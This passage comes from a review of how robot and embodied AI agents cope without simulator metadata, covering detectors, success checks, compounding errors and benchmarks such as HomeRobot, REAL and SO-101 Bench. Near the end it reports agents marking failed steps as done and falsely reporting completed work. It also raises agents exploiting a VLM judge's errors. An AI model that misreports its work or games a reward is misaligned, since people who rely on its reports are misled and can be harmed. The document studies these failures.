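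A VLM could replace such a checker. *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to describe the changes between video frames, given the actions performed, and then to rate progress towards the instruction. An agent trained with this rating as its reward did better than agents trained with simpler visual rewards, but worse than one trained with the simulator's true result. Dong and colleagues note that VLM judges work well when the relevant states look different and poorly when they look alike. It is also unclear how far agents learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

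### Metadata that remains in the interface

Training an agent's perception doesn't remove metadata from the commands it uses. *RoboAgent* trains one model in several basic capabilities, but one of them uses lists of candidate places and objects that can come from the simulator's set of available actions. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) withholds that set, along with object identifiers and the simulator's description of the scene, so the agent has to collect the relevant facts from images before it plans. But when the agent names an apple, the simulator still determines which apple the name refers to, and while the agent explores, the simulator reports whether each action worked.

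## What replaces metadata outside the simulator

A physical kitchen has no record of its contents that a robot could query. If an agent's inputs or commands depend on such a record, software on the robot has to estimate it from sensor readings. The lookup *m* = *g*(*s*) then gives way to

*m̂* = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

where *h* is a detector, a tracker or another program that works from the observations so far. The estimate can have the same format as the metadata, including names such as `apple 1`. But it can be wrong, and it can't list an apple that no sensor has detected.

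### A substitute for each item

| Metadata | What a physical robot can use | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Object list | An object detector, run on images from several viewpoints | Missed objects, wrong names |
| Identifier | A number for each detected object, which software matches across images by place and appearance | One object counted twice, two objects merged |
| Position | A depth camera, a pose tracker or a printed marker | Noise, missing depth on shiny surfaces, lost tracking |
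| Open or closed state | A model that judges the image, or a door sensor | Doors that are slightly ajar, out-of-date information |
| Success flag | Joint and gripper readings, images from before and after | Failures that leave little trace in the readings |
| Goal check | A VLM that judges the result, or a person | Unfinished tasks accepted as finished |

The agent in *FEIJOA* (Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues, 2026), built for a four-legged Spot robot with an arm, shows where identifier errors can come from. It searches a recorded colour and depth scan of the room for whatever the instruction mentions. The software divides space into 5 cm cubes and treats two detections as one object if the cubes they share make up at least 5% of the smaller detection. It also drops any object with fewer than three detections. Under these rules, two touching mugs could be merged into one object, and a spoon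 that appears in only two images would be left out.

Position estimates are most likely to fail while the robot is handling the object. *SimToolReal* (2026) tested a robot hand with tools such as screwdrivers and brushes, and errors in pose estimation caused 43.7% of the failures on the physical robot. The tracker struggled when the fingers covered a small tool, or when a tool looked the same from several sides or blended into the background.

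One possible replacement for success flags is the robot's own joint readings. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) tested this in simulated two-armed tasks, using only episodes that a simple check had marked as successful, rightly or wrongly. When the robot passed a cube from one arm to the other, a detector that used joint velocities caught 97% of the false successes, and one that used the camera caught 99%. When the robot inserted a peg, the figures were 65% and 94%. The joint figures are optimistic because the simulated sensors had no noise, and some of the velocity differences that distinguished false successes from real ones were around one part in a thousand.

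The agent also has to judge for itself whether it has met the goal. In RobotWorld, a set of 84 simulated tasks that hide the goal check from the agent, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that some agents stopped making corrections because they mistook an unfinished task for a finished one. Even a simulator's own check can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes a bottle-shaking task whose check reports success when the robot lifts the bottle 3 cm without shaking it.

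### Ten steps in a row

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 86% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will get all ten right only about 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰).

This figure changes a great deal if the robot can try again. If it notices every error and gets one retry per step, with the same 86% chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.14² = 98%. If it notices only half its errors, that probability is 92%. Errors may also have a common cause. For example, the robot might get 90% of steps right in nine rooms out of ten but only 50% in the tenth, which is badly lit. The average is still 86%, but because errors are concentrated in the tenth room, more tasks in the other rooms are free of them.

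| Assumption | All ten steps right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no retries | 22% |
| One retry per step, every error noticed | 82% |
| One retry per step, half the errors noticed | 44% |
| No retries, errors clustered in badly lit rooms | 31% |
| No retries, all ten steps fail or succeed together | 86% |

Correlated errors also make retries less useful. A detector that has labelled a tomato as an apple will probably repeat the mistake from the same viewpoint, so the robot should move its camera before retrying.

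Agarwal and colleagues ran 50 trials on the Spot robot, which completed 35 of them, 17 after recovering from a failed command or check. Without those recoveries, its success rate would have been 36% instead of 70%. It completed 81% of tasks that needed one or two skills, such as picking or wiping, and 62% of those that needed six or more.

### True and detected labels

The clearest test of how much detection errors hurt an agent's performance is to run the same agent with true and with detected labels. *HomeRobot* (Yenamandra, Khanna et al., 2023) made this comparison in simulated homes, where a robot had to find an object on one kind of furniture and move it to another. One agent used skills trained by reinforcement learning, and another followed hand-written rules. Each was tested with object masks from the simulator and with masks from DETIC, a detector that can look for objects by name.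 The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agents completed each stage.

| Stage completed | Trained, true masks | Trained, detected masks | Rules, true masks | Rules, detected masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the object | 66.6 | 21.7 | 54.1 | 28.7 |
| Picked it up | 61.1 | 10.2 | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| Found the destination | 50.9 | 6.2 | 31.5 | 5.3 |
| Placed it there | 14.8 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 0.4 |

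The trained agent found the object more often than the rule-based one when they used true masks, but less often when they used detected masks. One likely reason is that it had trained only on true masks, so it had never encountered a detector's mistakes. Another, suggested by Yenamandra and colleagues, is that the rule-based agent collected detections on a map, so one wrong label mattered less.

These numbers are old, and both agents depended on the masks more than a VLM agent would, because they didn't use the colour image directly. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024), which reports on a 61-team contest based on the same task, still names perception as the main bottleneck. The closest recent equivalent is the Embodied First Exam, where giving GPT-6 Astra the exact object state raised its success rate from 28% to 45%. That is a much smaller relative gain, though the tasks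 and the kind of metadata also differ.

HomeRobot also tested two agents in a physical apartment using the DETIC detector. One completed three of 20 episodes and the other completed four. Both did better than in simulation with the same detector, presumably because the physical test was easier. A physical score is therefore weak evidence of how much performance agents lose outside the simulator unless the tasks match.

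### The same agents on a simulated and a physical arm

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five systems on closely matched simulated and real tasks. Hickok built a simulated copy of a low-cost robot arm and its surroundings, then reproduced 45 simulated object layouts on a real table. Each system attempted all 45 layouts in both versions, without training on real data from this set-up. One system was a language-model agent in which GPT-6.1 Sol wrote code to locate and place objects and used Galaxea 0.5, a learned policy, to grasp them. The other four were learned policies working alone.

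| System | Simulated arm | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

None of the systems received simulator state in either version, so losing metadata didn't cause the drop. Some of the drop has simple physical causes. For example, the real plastic bin was lighter and easier to knock than the simulated one, and many of the larger objects were smaller in simulation than in reality.

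The language-model agent never handled the wrong object in its 16 physical failures. Seven were on the bin tasks, five of those because it knocked the bin. In three others it moved an object it should have left alone, and in the remaining six it broke the placement rules, for example by setting the object on top of another object named in the instruction. Similarly, in the Spot trials, physical skills caused 13 of the 15 failures, and misidentified objects or faulty reasoning caused only two. Recognition was evidently a smaller obstacle for these agents than for HomeRobot's, though that may not hold for smaller models or in rooms full of similar objects.

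### REAL

In REAL (July 2026), Mi and colleagues attempt to train a household agent on an interface that a physical robot can reproduce. The interface withholds the global object list, the positions of target objects, the simulator's object states and the goal locations. It keeps a list of furniture, with names such as `table_2`, because a robot could build one from an earlier scan of the home. The list doesn't describe what the furniture looks like or what is on it.

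To find an object, the agent uses four main search tools:

- `nav_to` drives to a piece of furniture.
- `walk_around` circles the furniture and reports the objects there.
- `show_object_by_category` puts a numbered mark on each visible object of a chosen type.
- `gaze_at` approaches a numbered object and centres it in the view.

The agent then uses the object's number to pick it up. Other tools place objects, open and close doors, or ask the user a question. If two clocks are on a table and the instruction is to fetch the white one, the tools mark both, and the agent has to choose the right number from the image. In one failed episode, it took the blue clock.

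In simulation, however, these tools use the simulator's own data instead of running a detector. `walk_around` reads the simulator's record of the objects on the furniture and returns their names as text. `show_object_by_category` uses the simulator's exact masks, and `gaze_at` uses exact positions. The agent therefore still receives a correct object list for one piece of furniture at a time, although Mi and colleagues describe the interface as free of "oracle perceptual APIs". Only the physical robot uses a detector, Grounded-SAM-2.

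#### Training and simulated results

The base model is Qwen3-VL-8B, and its vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. The model first copied demonstrations from a rule-based planner with access to the full state. Before picking up a target, the planner always checked whether it was visible. If it wasn't, the planner inspected objects of the same type in random order until it reached the right one. The demonstrations therefore include some of the looking around that an expert with full knowledge of the state would normally skip. For some tasks, a language model made the instruction vague and added a question to the user.

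The agent was then trained with reinforcement learning, using rewards computed from the simulator's records. The agent earned 1.5 points for each required change to the scene and 1 point for a useful question, and lost 2 points for putting an object on the wrong furniture. The table shows success rates on 241 test tasks and includes Gemini 3 Pro, which was not trained on the tools, for comparison.

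| Type of task | Copying only | Copying and reinforcement learning | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, similar furniture | 45.8% | 58.3% | 81.9% |
| Pick and place, similar furniture and objects | 30.4% | 33.9% | 39.3% |
| Opening and closing furniture | 35.4% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Vague instructions, questions allowed | 36.9% | 56.9% | 53.8% |

The 56.9% on vague instructions is the best result of any model in the study, but it is only two tasks ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (37 against 35 out of 65). Gemini was ahead on the other three types of instruction. The 8-billion-parameter model completed almost nothing before training, so this is still a large improvement.

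Mi and colleagues examined 100 of the trained agent's episodes, 53 of them failures. The agent confused objects in 25, left out a necessary action in 17, and lost track of its earlier actions in nine. In one of those nine, it carried a dog figurine back and forth between two desks until it ran out of steps.

#### Sixty physical episodes

Mi and colleagues then ran the agent, without further training, on a physical robot with two arms. A separate policy, which they had fine-tuned on 980 recordings of people controlling the robot, carried out commands such as "pick". The agent succeeded in 47 of 60 episodes (78.3%). It completed all the pick-and-place tasks, 80% of the tasks with doors and 55% of the tasks with vague instructions. Only two of the 13 failures came from misreading an image. The others came from motor errors, timeouts and the agent not asking questions when it should have.

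Individual movements were less reliable than one might expect from the 80% success rate on tasks with doors. In separate tests, the robot opened a door in 63.3% of attempts, picked up an object in 89.2%, placed it in a microwave in 74.2% and closed the door in 100%. If errors were independent and the robot had one attempt at each movement, it would complete the whole sequence 42% of the time. Retries probably explain part of the difference between 42% and 80%, but some tasks with doors may not have involved the microwave.

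The physical results are good evidence that the agent can work with a real detector, but weaker evidence for Mi and colleagues' conclusion that the design "successfully bridges the reality gap". On pick-and-place among similar objects, the agent scored 100% on the physical robot and 33.9% in simulation, so the physical tasks were probably easier.

Mi and colleagues also didn't train a second agent with a global object list or a "find" command and test it on the same robot, so their results can't show how much REAL's agent gained from training without those aids.

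### Starting with exact state

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* makes such a comparison, although only in simulation. One group of coding agents developed its robot programs with exact simulator state and then switched to camera images, while the other used camera images throughout. Each group worked on seven tasks, with three runs per task.

The group that started with exact state finished with a 52% success rate, compared with 46% for the camera-only group. This lead comes from a single task, Threading, where the rates were 86% and 2%. On the other six tasks, it averaged 47% and the camera-only group averaged 54%. The largest differences in favour of cameras were in Tool Hanging (16% against 63%) and Kitchen (33% against 62%).

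In Kitchen, the agents had developed a grasp that needed more precision than the cameras could provide. After the switch to cameras, they tended to patch their existing program instead of redesigning it. Agents can therefore still depend on metadata after they lose access to it. In Threading, by contrast, the early programs contained a strategy that still worked with cameras.

### The case for structured input

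The best argument for using object lists and coordinates is that real robots can obtain them. A detector produces a list of objects and a depth camera produces coordinates, so an agent that plans from such data doesn't necessarily depend on a simulator. In *Kinematic Analysis and Integration of Vision Algorithms for a Mobile Manipulator* (2025), printed markers gave object positions in a laboratory accurately enough to serve as the reference for testing a camera system. Some software also exposes structured information in ordinary use. A web browser, for instance, can give an agent the text and type of every button on a page.

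Structured input can also be easier to use than images. According to *CaP-X* (2026), coding agents for robots generally did worse when given images directly, but better when another model described the changes between images in text. Successful agents without image input created their own records. For example, they called perception tools and compared two blocks' heights to confirm that one was on top of the other.

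A scene graph goes further and stores the relations between objects as well, such as "mug on table". *ESCA*, a framework from 2025, builds one from images with a learned model that attaches a probability to each fact. To decide whether a door is open, the model scores the image against "open" and "not open" and computes

*P*(open) = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If they are 2.0 and 1.5, the probability is 62%. A simulator's `isOpen` field would contain only `True` or `False`, but an agent that receives 62% can tell that it should look again. ESCA passes on only the facts that matter for the instruction, because a full scene graph may make the agent's performance worse.

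A graph built in advance is also limited to what its builder thought to record. Agarwal and colleagues tested 103 descriptions of objects, such as "least ergonomic keyboard". An agent that searched the original scan found exactly the right objects for 94.2% of them, compared with 68.0% for a language model that read a prebuilt scene graph. Both scored 95.5% on spatial relations, which the graph stored, but on descriptions that needed further reasoning, the agent scored 100% and the language model 45.5%. Searching the scan took about 30 seconds per description, compared with 9 for reading the graph.

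### When structured input is acceptable

Structured input is acceptable if its source exists in deployment, the agent has trained on the kinds of errors that source makes, and the agent can notice when the input is wrong. If any of these conditions is not met, an agent that trained with exact metadata can fail when it has to rely on estimates instead.

REAL's list of furniture meets the first condition, but a command that finds any apple in the house meets it only if the robot has already seen the apple. The source also has to be accurate enough for the task. A depth camera can replace exact coordinates for reaching a box, but perhaps not for inserting a key.

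The errors in training must also resemble those that occur outside the simulator. *SimToolReal* trained its policy on noisy positions, and the policy could handle considerable noise on the physical robot, but it couldn't recover when the tracker lost the object completely. If a model isn't trained for the task, as with the off-the-shelf model in the Spot trials, the tests should at least include realistic errors.

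REAL doesn't fully meet this requirement, because its simulated object lists and masks contained no errors. Its real-world results suggest that an agent can sometimes do without such training if the detector is good and the agent can check the detector's output. The agent saw each numbered mark on the image itself, so it had a chance to notice a mark on the wrong object.

Access to the images can also help when a tool is missing. *RobotUse* (2026) tested two agents on 40 tasks, with and without a tool that proposes grasps. Without the tool, the RobotUse agent, which can inspect and correct its choices in the image, completed 15 tasks instead of 20. The CaP-X agent completed 7 instead of 18.

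### Errors that nobody notices

When an agent can't tell that its input is wrong, a small perception error can lead to a physical one. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), a robot arm had to stack rings on a rod. Its detector for the white ring returned the yellow one, and the arm came down on the rod and pressed it into the table until a safety stop halted the arm. In another trial, the agent mistook a rectangular hole for a square one and kept pushing a cube into it with increasing force.

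A robot may also report work that it hasn't done, as simulated agents did in VIGIL. Agarwal and colleagues replayed 20 placing and wiping steps that had failed on the Spot robot and recorded how often the agent marked the step as done and moved on. It did so nine times when given only a text message about the robot's status, and six times when given images from before and after the action. When it also received the verdict of a separate VLM that had judged only that step, it did so twice.

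The last figure makes this VLM look better than it is, because the 20 sampled steps were all failures that it had correctly identified. The first two figures show the risk more directly. A status message may mean only that the arm has finished moving, but an agent that has learned to trust a simulator's success flag could take it to mean that the plate is on the shelf. If the agent wrongly reports that it has put medicine in the fridge, someone who relies on that report may not check until the medicine has spoiled.

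False reports can also affect later robots. Developers often use a robot's own success check to select recordings for training, so a failed attempt that passes the check becomes an example to copy. In Bedi's simulated tasks, 48% of the cube transfers and 32% of the peg insertions that passed the check had failed. He disturbed the objects to cause failures, so the rates in ordinary use may be much lower.
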